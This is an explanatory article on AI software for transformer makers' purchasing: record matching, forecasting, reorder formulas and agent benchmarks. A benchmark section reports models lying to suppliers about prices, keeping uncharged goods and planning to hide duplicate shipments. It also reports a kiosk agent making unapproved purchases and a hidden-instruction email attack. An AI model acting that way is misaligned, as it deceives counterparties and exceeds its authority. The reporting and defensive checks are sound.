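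Order books may overstate demand. Reuters reported that some developers reserve factory slots without a specific project, and analysts cited in The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* suspect that buyers are booking the same capacity with several suppliers. Manufacturers have reason to worry about this, because those that expanded during the housing boom of 2004 to 2007 suffered badly after the financial crisis and are cautious about building new plants as a result. The advisory council recommended a shared national forecast of transformer demand, which would address the problem more directly than anything a single firm could learn from its own files.

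Transformer manufacturers told the advisory council that a shortage of workers was among the biggest obstacles to expansion, and the draft attributes the shortage to the training required, the working conditions and the rural location of some plants. The evidence is testimony from employers who were also asking for government help, not a count of vacancies. It mostly concerns the people who build transformers, and Aerium's software can't do their work.

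It might help more with the retirements that Trotman mentioned, at least in the office. A buyer may add two weeks to every date from a certain supplier without ever having told anyone. If someone recorded both the dates the supplier promised and the dates its parts arrived, the firm could recover her rule by comparing them.

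## How scattered records are joined

A supplier's promised delivery dates are often in emails and the actual dates in the ERP system, perhaps under different order numbers. Someone has to match these records before comparing the dates. According to Scott, Aerium's software gathers, cleans and centralizes this kind of data, but the company has not published how. Other systems of this type mostly follow a similar sequence of steps, though Aerium's may differ in the details. Researchers have tested several of these steps separately.

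### From files to fields

The ERP system is usually the easiest source to connect. The customer gives the software a read-only account. The software copies the tables it needs, then collects new and changed rows every few minutes or every night. For email, the customer's IT department can open selected mailboxes, such as a shared purchasing address. Spreadsheets are harder to connect because anyone can insert a column and shift the prices one column to the right.

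The software then extracts the text from emails and PDFs and uses a language model to fill in database fields for the supplier, part number, quantity, unit price, currency and expiry date. Arithmetic can catch some mistakes. If a quote lists 18 bushings for a total of $4,320 and the model returns a unit price of $420 instead of $240, multiplying the price by the quantity reveals the error. A wrong expiry date is harder to catch because nothing else in the quote depends on it.

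*Automating Information Extraction and Retrieval for Industrial Spare Parts Pooling* (Bulloni, Felici and colleagues, 2026) addresses the closely related problem of sharing spare parts among plants whose free-text descriptions have inconsistent names, duplicates and incomplete part references. For each new description, the system finds similar ones that people have already labeled and gives them to a language model as examples. It also restricts the model to an agreed list of labels, which stops it from inventing fields but not from entering a voltage as a current. The examples improved extraction substantially where labeled data was scarce, as it would be at a new customer.

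The next step is to match corresponding columns and convert their values to common units. In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, Steiner and Bizer (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to set up the entire process of joining records, with three datasets each for video games, companies and music releases. They compared the results with those of graduate students who had done the same work by hand. The model matched all 67 columns correctly, as the students did, even where a column was called only "Attribute_1".

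Unit conversion was less reliable. Conventional code handled it and treated an album length of "2000" as 2,000 minutes, when the figure was almost certainly in seconds. A factory's price of "6.35" with no unit could be misread in the same way.

The model's setup took about two hours of computing and $9 per case, compared with at least 19 hours of a student's time. But the datasets were public, so some may have been in GPT-5.2's training data. Each dataset was also a single flat table, while an ERP system typically spreads one purchase order over several linked tables, which this method does not handle.

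### Finding the same part twice

If each of two plants has 50,000 part records, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, too many to examine closely. The software therefore first finds a short list of candidate matches for each record at one plant. Keeping 20 candidates per record leaves a million pairs.

One way to find candidates is to look for shared words and numbers, giving more weight to rare ones. This works well for part numbers but doesn't match one plant's "bshg" with another's "bushing". Another way is to have a language model turn each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. Embeddings handle synonyms but tend to blur small differences between parts, such as 25 kV and 35 kV. Karapiperis, Papadakis and Koubarakis (2026), in *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution*, tested both methods on retail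 listings and found that combining them usually kept the most true matches. On one dataset, the combination kept 95% of true matches with five candidates per product. Later steps only use these candidates, so they can't recover the other 5%.

The software then scores each remaining pair from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that both records describe the same thing. It treats the pair as a match if the score reaches a chosen threshold. A simple scoring rule might count shared words, while a language model can compare the descriptions field by field.

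Two measures describe how well the matching works. **Precision** is the share of declared matches that are correct. **Recall** is the share of true matches that the software finds. Suppose two plants have 1,000 parts in common, and the software declares 900 matches, of which 810 are correct. Its precision is 90% and its recall is 81%. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Researchers often combine the two into their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is about 0.85 here.

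Many systems use two thresholds. They accept pairs scoring above the upper threshold, reject pairs scoring below the lower one, and send the doubtful pairs in between to a person.

### One copper wire with three part numbers

In an invented example, a transformer manufacturer has three plants that buy the same enameled copper wire under different part numbers. The Canadian plant buys it on spools that each hold 45 kg.

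| Plant | Part number | Description | Listed price | US dollars per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | CW-200-180 | Copper wire, enameled, 2.00 mm, 180 °C | $13.50 per kg | 13.50 |
| Second | 70-1182 | MAG WIRE CU .0787 IN 180C | $6.35 per lb | 14.00 |
| Canadian | E-2CU | Enam. Cu 2 mm, spool | C$842.40 per spool | 13.00 |

A pound is 0.4536 kg, so $6.35 a pound is $14.00 a kilogram. At 1.44 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, a spool costs US$585, which is $13.00 a kilogram for 45 kg of wire. The packing slip might show 48 kg because it includes the reel. Software that used this weight would calculate $12.19 a kilogram and make the cheapest wire look cheaper than it is.

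The diameters also need converting, and 0.0787 inches is 2.00 mm. "Mag wire" is short for magnet wire, the trade's name for enameled winding wire. The first two records therefore agree on everything important, so the software can give the pair a high score.

The third record has no temperature rating. Enameled wire comes in several ratings, and a coil designed for 180 °C wire may fail early if the plant uses 155 °C wire. The price difference of about 4% could reflect a good discount or a cheaper grade, so it isn't enough to identify the rating. The software gives the pair a score of 0.85 and sends it to a buyer, who finds the supplier's data sheet and confirms that the rating is 180 °C, so all three records are for the same wire.

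If the first plant uses 12,000 kg a year and the second uses 8,000 kg, linking their records could save $4,000 a year by getting the second plant the first one's price. Also linking the Canadian record could save another $10,000 a year by bringing the price for both plants down to $13.00.

A false match could cost more. Suppose the Canadian wire was actually rated at 155 °C, and the software linked the records without anyone checking the match. The first plant orders the cheaper wire and winds a transformer with it before an inspector notices the label on an empty spool. Rewinding costs $25,000 and the customer charges $15,000 for late delivery. The total of $40,000 equals four years of savings from a correct match. If nobody notices, the transformer might fail at the customer's site. A receiving clerk might instead spot the wrong wire on the first day, in which case the firm would lose only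 a few weeks.

These costs can be used to set the two thresholds. Let *p* be the probability that the records match, *F* the cost of a false match, *M* the cost of a missed one, and *R* the cost of a person's check, assuming that the person gets it right. The software should decide for itself only when its expected loss is smaller than *R*:

**accept if p > 1 − R/F; reject if p < R/M; otherwise ask a person**

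If a manual check costs $10, the thresholds for the wire are 0.99975 and 0.001, so a person should look at nearly every plausible pair. For a bolt, a false match might cost $50 and a missed one $20, which gives thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5. The software can then decide most cases alone. The calculation depends on accurate scores, meaning that about 80% of the pairs that score 0.8 should be real matches.

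### How well language models match records

Published scores for record matching vary widely, even on the same data, because studies set up the test differently. For example, three studies used Abt-Buy, a standard test set of listings from two retailers. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) used 2,194 pairs from it, half of them true matches and the rest easy, randomly chosen non-matches. In *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues used a harder selection in which only about 11% of pairs were true matches. Karapiperis and colleagues started from the two full catalogs, so their software also had to find the candidate pairs.

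| Study | Method | F1 on Abt-Buy |
|---|---|---|
| *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* | Word-overlap rule | 0.950 |
| *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* | Language model, no training examples | 0.948 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, no training examples | 0.872 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, trained on the task | 0.944 |
| Karapiperis and colleagues | Gemma 4 12B, no training examples | 0.872 |
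| Karapiperis and colleagues | GPT-5, no training examples | 0.629 |

A rule that counts shared words did as well as a language model on the easy pairs. A software vendor could therefore report 95% on a test that needed no AI. A customer should ask how the vendor chose the non-matching pairs, and whether those pairs included parts that differ only in voltage or coating.

However, the rule and the model made different mistakes. They disagreed on 131 pairs, and each was right on about half of them. If a person had correctly decided those 131 pairs, the errors would have fallen from more than 100 to 41. Adding instructions about part numbers to the model's prompt lowered its F1 score to 0.914.

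There is reason to doubt GPT-5's low score. Karapiperis and colleagues blame long, wordy descriptions, but the much smaller Gemma model handled the same ones. GPT-5 also found only 28% of the true matches from the combined candidate list, but 58% from a list that contained fewer true matches. Something in the setup may have been at fault. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini also both date from 2025, and newer models have overtaken them, so neither score is a good guide to what a vendor could achieve now.

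Zhang and colleagues' results on unfamiliar file layouts may hold up better. In their book dataset, one of nine, 82% of the true matches in the test set had column combinations that did not occur in training. A trained model that outputs only a match score reached an F1 of 0.65 there, while GPT-4.1-mini, with no training on the task, reached 0.94. A matcher that a vendor trains on its first customer's files could also do poorly on the second customer's.

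The most relevant evidence from daily operation comes from DoorDash, the delivery company, which has to link billions of merchant listings to a single catalog. In *Retrieve, Match, Escalate*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that finds 20 candidate matches for each listing and scores them with a small language model. The system accepts matches that score above an upper threshold, set so that at least 98% of accepted links are correct. Doubtful pairs go to an AI agent that can look at product photographs and search the web, and people audit a sample of the results.

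On the hardest pairs, an agent using GPT-5.4 was right 96.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for trained staff. In one case, two listings for a six-quart Dutch oven had almost identical names, and both a staff member and an auditor had called them a match. The agent looked up the barcode and found that one pot was stainless steel and the other enameled cast iron. Adding the agent stage raised the share of listings DoorDash could link automatically from 68% to 77%.

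Checking a pair of records with an agent costs about 50,000 times as much as scoring it with the small model if the agent uses GPT-5.4, and about 7,000 times as much if it uses the open model that DoorDash has since switched to. The open model's links are just as precise, but it finds 88% of the true matches, compared with 92% for GPT-5.4. Sending even one pair in a hundred to the open model raises the average cost per pair 71-fold. A manufacturer has far fewer records than DoorDash, so it can afford to check a larger share of them.

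A factory may not have all of DoorDash's advantages, though. A custom bushing may have no barcode, photograph or web page. Reused part numbers could also cause false matches, as reused barcodes did at DoorDash. On a test set full of pairs with the same barcode but conflicting names, the small model found only 20% of the true matches at 98% precision. Retraining raised that share to 77%.

Language models can also keep costs down by labeling training data for a cheaper program instead of judging every pair. Steiner and Bizer estimated that having GPT-5.2 judge all their candidate pairs would have cost $466. Instead, they had it label a few thousand informative pairs for $4.95 and trained conventional matchers on those. These matchers averaged an F1 of 0.937, compared with 0.894 for the students' hand-built matchers.

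### Storing links and choosing between values

Once the software has matched the records, it stores the connections between them. Many systems do this with a knowledge graph, a database in which each part, supplier, order or product is a point and each relationship is a link. A bushing might have links to the suppliers that sell it, the open orders that include it and the transformers that need it. If a supplier recalls a batch, the software can follow the links to the affected transformers.

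Chethan (2026), in *Semantic Graph Unification for Industrial Digital Threads*, built such a graph at Siemens's software division from 11 simulated factory systems. One difficulty was that a "part" in an ERP system is not quite the same as a "component" in engineering software. For example, an ERP system may have one number for every revision of a bushing, while the engineers have a separate entry for each. Experts had to define which kinds of records could be equivalent before the software could link them.

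The tests included 16 problems for the software to find, such as a process drifting out of its normal range. The software found all 16 when it had the links between systems, but only five when it didn't. This supports joining records, but not very strongly, because the developers wrote the tests and the data was artificial.

Matched records often contain conflicting values, such as the 12-week and 16-week lead times for the transformer bushings. The software needs a rule for choosing between them, such as taking the newest value or the one from the most trusted source. Steiner and Bizer had GPT-5.2 pick the rules by comparing their results with its own answers for the correct values. The final values were right 76% of the time, or 77% when the model could search the web, compared with 82% when people supplied the correct values. Much of the gap came from companies' revenues and headquarters,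 where the data was older than the model's knowledge. The tests covered only 15 to 23 items per case, so small differences could be due to chance.

No rule will always be right. The newer lead time might be a salesperson's guess, for example, while the older one came from a signed confirmation. A well-designed system therefore keeps both values, with the source and date of each and the name of anyone who confirmed it. A planner who doubts the 16-week figure can open the supplier's email. Keeping the original records also makes a false match easier to undo.

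Stale data can undo the benefit of a correct match. If the Canadian plant's $13.00 quote is six months old and copper wire has since risen by 5%, the current price is $13.65 and the $10,000 saving is gone. When a value changes, the software should recheck anything that depends on it, and it should show when each source last updated. A broken mailbox connection is especially risky because the screen looks the same as when suppliers have sent no changes.

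### Questions in plain English

Once the records are joined, a manager might ask, "Which orders over $50,000 will be late?" A language model can translate this into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The query may run without errors and still return the wrong answer if the model lacks the firm's definitions. For example, "late" could mean after the date the customer requested or after the date the firm promised.

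*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,066 questions from five areas of business, most of which required knowledge of internal rules and measures. Even with the relevant company documents, the best system answered only 15.9% of the English questions correctly. The result dates from June, and newer models may do better, but it suggests that a firm is unlikely to get reliable figures soon after connecting a chatbot to its ERP system.

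Older tests also found that business questions were harder than the standard ones. *Agent Bain vs. Agent McKinsey* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found its questions about invented companies about 21% harder than those in BIRD, a widely used public test. *BenchPress* (2025) reported a large drop in accuracy when the same models moved from public tests to real company queries. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in both papers, so the size of the gap is out of date. The reason for the gap may still apply, though, since companies rarely publish their queries and developers have little realistic material to practice on.

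*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) drew on a study of six companies and concluded that business questions typically span several systems and need steps that SQL can't express. Joining the records beforehand removes part of this difficulty. A vendor can also write down the firm's definitions once, in a semantic layer, and have the model build its queries from them, though someone at the firm still has to decide what terms such as "late" mean. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) describes this approach.

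### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Trotman wants Aerium to capture what employees know as well as what they have filed. Software can do this when the knowledge shows up in the records, as it does when the buyer adds two weeks to one supplier's dates.

Her reasons are harder to recover. If she stopped buying from a cheaper supplier in 2019, the order history shows the change but not whether the cause was poor quality, a payment dispute or a friend at the other firm. Software that has only the price data might recommend going back to the cheaper supplier. Rare events are also a problem, because someone who has handled one mill closure in 30 years has left only one example to learn from.

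The firm can ask her, preferably while she still works there. But experienced people often can't explain how they make a judgment until a specific case comes up. A useful system might therefore show her a short question when she overrides a recommendation, and store her answer in the part's record. She also has to be willing to reply, and an employee who suspects the software will replace her has little reason to be thorough.

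Augmented Industries, a startup founded in Cambridge, England, sells a tool that helps technicians record what they know and turn it into training material. Early users, including Siemens, report that new workers become productive up to 29% faster, according to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Cambridge-founded start-up raises €4.5M to accelerate AI tools for industrial technicians*. That figure is the best result, and it came from customers the startup chose to mention. Those technicians were also recording their knowledge on purpose, which is a much easier starting point than an inbox.

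### Who can see the joined data

An advantage of scattered records is that few people can see all of them. A shop supervisor may have access to the production schedule but not to profit margins. If the software copies both into one database and answers questions through a single account that can read everything, the supervisor could learn the margin on a job by asking. The software needs to carry over each source's permissions and apply them to every answer, including summaries. It also needs to update those permissions when someone changes jobs or leaves.

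A purchasing manager's inbox may contain salary discussions and medical notes as well as delivery dates, so connecting the software to a shared purchasing address is safer than connecting it to everyone's email.

Many supply contracts require the buyer to keep prices confidential, and some may not allow the buyer to share them with a software company at all. An agent that has been given several suppliers' prices could include one supplier's price in a request to another. An agent that searches the web, as DoorDash's does, could also reveal a customer's name or an unreleased part number to the search provider.

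The software vendor could also join records from different customers. If two competing transformer manufacturers use the same software and buy steel from the same mill, the vendor holds the prices both pay. It could keep the data separate, or it could use one customer's prices to tell the other what a good price is. That would help the second customer but probably breach the first one's contract. Aerium has not said how it separates customers' data or whether it trains models on that data.

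## How models and agents watch operations and place orders

Aerium has not said how it divides the work between its AI agents and the custom machine learning models that Scott mentioned. In a common arrangement, statistical models predict quantities, such as how many bushings a factory will use next month, while agents built on language models read suppliers' emails, query the database, draft orders and follow up on unanswered messages. Ordinary code does the arithmetic and enforces fixed limits. People set the limits and decide the difficult cases.

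A language model can also produce a demand forecast, but it costs more to run than a statistical model and may give a different answer each time. A statistical model is easy to test on past data, but it can't read an email saying that a supplier's kiln will be out of service until March.

### Forecasting demand, lead times and prices

The simplest demand forecasts correct the previous forecast by part of its error. Suppose the forecast for last week was 40 bushings and the factory used 50. A model that corrects for a fifth of the error will forecast 42 this week. A model that corrects for half will forecast 45, so it responds faster to a real change in demand but also reacts more to a single odd week. Machine learning models can also use other information, such as the season or the number of quotations customers are considering.

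A transformer factory can often judge which parts it will need better from signed contracts than from past use. If it has contracts for 60 transformers that each need three bushings, it will need 180 bushings, regardless of how many it used last year. The forecast matters mainly for orders that customers haven't placed yet.

A lead-time model learns from each supplier's promised and actual delivery dates. It should predict a range, for example that half of a supplier's orders arrive within 12 weeks and nine in ten within 16. When a supplier has only three past deliveries, the model has little to learn from and must rely partly on data from similar suppliers.

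Metal prices are much harder to predict, so a manufacturer may get more use from a model that checks quotes. If a supplier usually charges $2 a kilogram above the current copper price for wire, the manufacturer has reason to question a quote that is $3 above it.

A customer can test any of these models by hiding the last six months of data from it and comparing its predictions with what happened. The vendor should also show that the model beats a simple rule, such as assuming next month will match this month.

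### When to order more

For a part that a factory uses every week, the forecasts feed into a reorder point, the stock level at which the firm should place a new order. Stock here means the parts on the shelf plus those on order, minus any that the firm already owes to late jobs. A standard formula is:

**reorder point = dL + z√(Lσd² + d²σL²)**

- *d* is average weekly demand.
- *L* is the average lead time in weeks.
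- *σd* is the standard deviation of weekly demand, a measure of how much it varies.
- *σL* is the standard deviation of the lead time, in weeks.
- *z* is the service factor, which sets how much protection the firm wants against running out.

The first part, *dL*, is the amount the factory expects to use while it waits for a delivery. The rest is safety stock. Inside the square root, *Lσd²* accounts for variation in demand during the wait, and *d²σL²* accounts for variation in the length of the wait, since the factory uses another *d* units each extra week.

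Suppose a factory uses an average of 40 standard bushings a week, with a standard deviation of 10. The lead time averages 12 weeks, with a standard deviation of three. The firm wants a 95% chance of not running out before each delivery, which means a *z* of 1.645. The reorder point is 480 + 1.645 × √(1,200 + 14,400), or about 685 bushings.

If the supplier became more consistent and the standard deviation of its lead time fell to 1.5 weeks, the reorder point would be 480 + 1.645 × √(1,200 + 3,600), or about 594. The firm could hold 91 fewer bushings, which at $240 each would free about $22,000. Halving the variation in demand instead would reduce the stock by only six bushings, because most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the supplier.

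The saving depends on deliveries being more predictable. If the software reports a narrower range but the supplier is as erratic as before, a reorder point of 594 raises the risk of running out before a delivery from 5% to about 18%. A better model can still help even if the supplier doesn't change. It might show that the supplier takes about nine weeks in summer and 15 in winter, so the firm can use a different reorder point for each season. Before it cuts its stock, the firm should check that the model's errors on new deliveries have shrunk.

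The formula assumes that demand in one week doesn't affect demand in the next, that demand and lead times vary independently, and that total demand during the lead time roughly follows a bell curve. It also assumes that the averages are stable and that the firm checks its stock continuously. A shortage can break several of these assumptions at once. When every transformer manufacturer is busy, each one uses more bushings and waits longer for them, so the formula recommends too little stock.

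The service factor can be calculated from costs. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), a test of AI models as stock managers, charges $20 for each unit of demand the firm can't meet and $1 a week for each unit it holds. The appropriate level of protection is then 20 ÷ (20 + 1), or about 95%.

None of this works for parts the firm buys for a single job. For those, the planner counts back from the delivery date, allowing for assembly time and the supplier's lead time.

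### From a delay notice to a purchase order

An agent is more useful when something changes after the buyer has placed the order. In the invented order for ten transformers, due in week 20, suppose the firm ordered the 18 missing bushings at the start, at $240 each, for delivery in week 12. In week four the supplier emails to say that they will be five weeks late. An agent might then take these steps:

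1. It extracts the purchase order number, part number and new delivery date from the email. The bushings will now arrive in week 17.
2. It looks up the purchase order in the ERP system and finds the customer's order that depends on it. Ordinary code recalculates the schedule. After five weeks of assembly, the transformers will be finished in week 22, two weeks late, and the contract charges $5,000 a week for lateness.
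3. It looks for alternatives. The 12 bushings in stock are enough for four transformers, so the firm could deliver those on time and the other six late. Another plant has 20 of the same bushing but needs them for its own job. An approved second supplier offers 18 at $290 each in ten weeks, which would finish the job in week 19.
4. It drafts a purchase order to the second supplier for $5,220 and a request to cancel the first order. It shows both to the buyer, along with the original email, the new dates and the cost of each option.
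5. The buyer calls the first supplier, which agrees to cancel, and then approves the new order. Code checks that the second supplier is on the approved list and that the total is within the buyer's spending limit, then enters the order in the ERP system.
6. The agent sends the order and checks two days later whether the supplier has confirmed the date. If it hasn't, the agent sends a reminder.

The change costs $900 and avoids $10,000 in late charges. Even if the first supplier refused to cancel, the firm would spend $5,220 and keep 18 spare bushings. The buyer may have information the agent lacks, for example that this customer's site won't be ready until week 24 and the customer would accept a delay.

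Each step can go wrong, and different errors need different checks.

| Error | Possible harm | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads 05/04 as May 4 when the supplier means April 5 | The firm pays for a replacement it doesn't need | Ask the supplier to confirm any large change with the month in words |
| The agent links the email to an order for a similar bushing | The firm replaces the wrong part and misses the real delay | Require the order number, part number and supplier all to match |
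| The connection fails and the agent sends the order twice | The firm receives 36 bushings | Give each order a unique code so that the ERP system rejects a second copy |
| A thief poses as the supplier and sends new bank details | The firm pays the thief | Deny the agent access to bank details and have a person call the supplier |
| An email contains hidden instructions to send competitors' quotes | The supplier learns confidential prices | Give the agent only that supplier's records when it writes the reply |

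The last two errors do harm only if the agent has more access than it needs. To handle the delay, it has to read stock and order records and create a draft, but it doesn't need to pay invoices, edit supplier accounts or approve its own orders.

Human reviewers will catch some of the other mistakes, but only if the screen shows enough information. A buyer who sees only "Replace 18 delayed bushings?" and a button can't tell that the agent matched the supplier's email to the wrong order. Showing the supplier's sentence beside the extracted date takes little space and makes the error much easier to spot.

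### How well agents handle purchasing in an ERP system

The closest public test to this kind of work is ERP-Bench. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) built its 300 tasks in Odoo, a widely used open-source ERP system, with advice from ten people who each had at least five years' experience with ERP systems. In a typical task, the agent has to fill customers' orders from stock, suppliers and the firm's own factory at the lowest cost. It must also meet deadlines, minimum order quantities and policies that appear only in notes on the supplier's record. A solver calculated the best possible result for each task, and a program checked the records the agent left behind.

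Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, attempted the tasks. Across 15,000 attempts, they followed every rule 25.9% of the time and found a best solution 17.4% of the time.

These averages include weak models and clumsy ways of working. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 60.7% of the tasks at least once in five tries when it could write code that exchanged data directly with Odoo, and 38.3% when it had to look at screenshots and click a mouse. Code cost about $5 a task, compared with $33 for screenshots. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude when both used code. Solving a task once in five tries is a generous standard for software that places real orders, because a supplier will act on the first attempt.

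Both companies have since released stronger models, so the scores are probably out of date. Rana and Ivanov also did not measure how well people do the same tasks, and some of the harder ones would take a human buyer a long time.

Most of the agents' failures came from breaking an explicit rule, such as a deadline or a supplier's minimum quantity. When agents followed all the rules, their solutions were usually close to the best possible. A vendor can guard against such failures with ordinary code that checks a draft against the rules before anyone sends it, but someone at the firm has to write the rules down first. The benchmark leaves out negotiation and decisions that rest on a manager's unwritten judgment, and its instructions are more explicit than many real requests from colleagues.

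### Managing stock for months

Deb and Krishnan's test covers 26 simulated weeks at an electronics importer. Unlike ERP-Bench, which checks the result of a single task, it reflects how a buyer's earlier decisions affect later ones. Each week the agent sees the stock, recent demand, freight prices, port waiting times and supplier reports, then places an order and explains its reasoning in writing. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 a unit and takes one week.

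On their scale, 0 is the result of a fixed stock rule that ignores all news, and 1 is the average result of a statistical method that receives the same reports as the agent. The method has an advantage because it is also given the true probability of each type of disruption. Each model played each of 50 scenarios once.

| Model | Disruptions identified | Average score | Scenarios in which it beat the stock rule |
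|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models identified most disruptions, usually in the week they began, yet two of them did worse on average than a rule that ignored the news. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the port was congested, then stopped ordering by sea because it had 104 units in transit, even though those units were stuck behind the same congestion. The importer ended with four weeks of empty shelves, which cost $660 to $823 a week. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted when a canal closed for two weeks. It paid for air freight, locked in freight rates for four weeks and ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already on the way and customers bought about 20 a week.

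A manufacturer should therefore ask for separate evidence on alerts and on orders. Any of these models might have given useful warnings, but the importer would have saved money by ignoring two of them when placing orders. Deb and Krishnan finished their runs in July 2026, and the test covers one product, so newer models and other products could give different results.

A firm can combine a formula with a language model. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared each method alone and two combinations in 1,320 simulated scenarios. In one combination, the language model saw the formula's recommendation and could change it. In the other, the language model estimated demand and lead times, and the formula set the order. The scores below are for Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand with no leftover stock, which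 is practically impossible.

| Method | All scenarios | Stable demand, reliable delivery | Unreliable delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.802 | 0.154 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 | 0.653 | 0.353 |
| Formula advises, language model orders | 0.538 | 0.771 | 0.385 |
| Language model estimates, formula orders | 0.501 | 0.780 | 0.218 |

The formula did best against the language model when demand varied randomly around a steady average, because the model sometimes mistook chance variation for a trend. It did worst when deliveries were unreliable and a quarter of orders never arrived. The formula had no way to detect the loss, but the language model could often infer that an order was missing. Few factories lose a quarter of their orders, so the test exaggerates the formula's weakness, but many have suppliers that stop responding.

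Acting alone, the language model barely adjusted its stock to costs. It had stock left over in 74% of periods when a shortage and a surplus were equally costly, and in 76% when a shortage was 19 times as costly. For the formula, the share rose from 47% to 60%. This is a good reason to let a formula set the safety stock and use a language model to detect when the formula's assumptions have failed.

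*AIM-Bench* (2025), by Zhao, Xie and colleagues, tested agents in five simulated supply chains and found that they share some well-known human weaknesses. The agents relied too heavily on earlier demand figures when placing orders, and their orders produced the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in what customers buy become large swings in what firms order from suppliers.

*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the Beer Game, a classroom exercise designed to show the same effect. The agent ran a shop that ordered from a wholesaler over 25 turns. One method, in which several copies of a model discussed each order, produced the lowest costs of nine methods with DeepSeek-V3 (19,400) but the highest with GPT-4.1 (54,700). Both models are old, but the result suggests that a vendor should retest its whole system whenever it changes the underlying model.

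### Running a business for a year

The longest tests come from Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI systems run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries run late and reliable suppliers go out of business. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

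OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 and cost $104 a run in model fees, compared with $810 for Astra, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Progress has been fast. Grok 4.3 finished with $35, while Grok 4.7, tested in September, averaged $10,537. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, about four times Astra's average.

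Models with strong general capabilities don't always buy well. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two highest-rated models on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, came 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It also identified the task as a likely test and recalled details of the research paper describing it, so it might perform better or worse with real suppliers.

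Some models that bargained harder did so dishonestly. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a can of soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

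Such tricks can be profitable in a one-year game with simulated wholesalers. But a transformer manufacturer may depend on the same steel mill for decades, and a single invented quote could damage that relationship. Software could reduce the risk by checking every price in an outgoing email against a stored quote. It would be harder to catch an agent that didn't mention an extra pallet.

In an experiment at a newspaper's office, one agent ran a vending kiosk with $1,000 of real money and another acted as its chief executive. The business bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, Futurism reported. The second agent evidently wasn't an adequate check on the first. A list of permitted products would have blocked all three purchases.

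In the newest test with real money, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the latest models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon) each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money by the end. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. This is weak evidence about factory purchasing, because most people would also fail to make a profit in the first three days of a new business, and reordering copper wire doesn't require a business idea.

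Office work is a closer comparison. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. A research group's tasks differ from a purchasing department's, but the result is a reason not to assume that the latest models can do a whole job unsupervised.

### Advice, approval and automatic orders

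A manufacturer can limit what an agent does in three main ways. With read-only access, the agent can look up records and give advice, but a person enters any order by hand. With approval, the agent prepares each order and a person decides whether to send it. With automatic action, the agent sends orders on its own within fixed limits. There is no public information on which of these Aerium uses, and it may differ by customer or task.

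Read-only advice is the safest start, though a buyer can still act on a bad recommendation. It also makes the agent easy to test, because the firm can compare the agent's advice with what its buyers did and how each order turned out. But buyers still have to enter orders and follow up on them, which may be the work they most wanted to hand over.

Baek and colleagues compared approval with a form of automatic action in a classroom experiment. The 69 participants managed stock under three arrangements, in simulations based on real sales data. The researchers also ran the formula and the language model without people.

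| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula advises, person orders | 0.466 |
| Formula and language model advise, person orders | 0.534 |
| Language model orders, person gives guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Formula orders, no person | 0.376 |
| Language model orders with the formula's advice, no person | 0.482 |

People did best when they saw the language model's recommendation and reasoning and then decided each order themselves. For example, they could step in when the model failed to notice a missing order. With only occasional guidance from a person, the average score was slightly lower than with no person at all.

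The participants were in a classroom, though, and managed one product at a time. A buyer with 200 drafts to approve in a morning might start approving them without reading, especially if the first 50 were fine. The study also used smaller models that newer ones have overtaken, and Baek and colleagues accept that better models or better ways of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the gap.

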